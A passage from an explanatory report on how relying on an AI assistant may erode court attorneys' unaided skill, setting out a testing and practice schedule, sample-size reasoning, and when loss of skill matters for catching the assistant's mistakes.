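| After three months | Decide 30 new files alone |
| Every week from then on | Spend an hour deciding files alone and see the correct answer after each one |
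| Every six months | Decide 30 new files alone, then some with planted wrong recommendations |

The half that waits for the assistant is the comparison group. With 20 attorneys deciding 30 files each, each half decides 300 files per test, which gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent accuracy. The court will need more attorneys if some are much better than others. At four minutes per file, each test takes an attorney two hours. Thirty files are too few to judge an individual attorney, because someone whose true accuracy is 80 percent will score 70 percent or less about 13 percent of the time.

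Attorneys should know when the tests are coming and have the same time per file on every test. If scores fall, the court can take the assistant away for two weeks and test again to see whether the loss is temporary. None of these studies tested how much practice is enough, so the weekly hour is a guess that the court should adjust based on its test results.

New attorneys need more than an hour a week, because they have no skill to maintain yet. They should decide every file alone and see the assistant's answer afterwards, until their unaided scores are close to those of experienced colleagues.

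### When losing a skill matters

Some loss of skill is acceptable if decisions improve overall. Suppose attorneys are right 88 percent of the time before they start using the assistant and 94 percent with it, but their unaided accuracy falls to 80 percent. The court still makes fewer mistakes overall unless the assistant is unavailable for more than 43 percent of the files. If occasional breakdowns were the only concern, the court could accept the loss of skill. It could also postpone files until the assistant was working again, which is harder for a doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy.

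The loss of skill matters more when people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. An attorney who can no longer work out whether four years have passed can't tell when the assistant has got it wrong. The loss also matters if decisions become worse even with the AI. If AI use caused the whole fall in detection in Poland, patients were worse off even when the AI was on.

A court will also need people to label its test files in ten years, and today's trainees can't take over that work if they have never decided a file alone.

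Other skills can fade without much harm. Attorneys may become slower at finding a date in 55 pages, but this matters little if they can still tell whether a quoted passage settles the question and notice when an important document is missing. The court should spend its practice time on those two skills.
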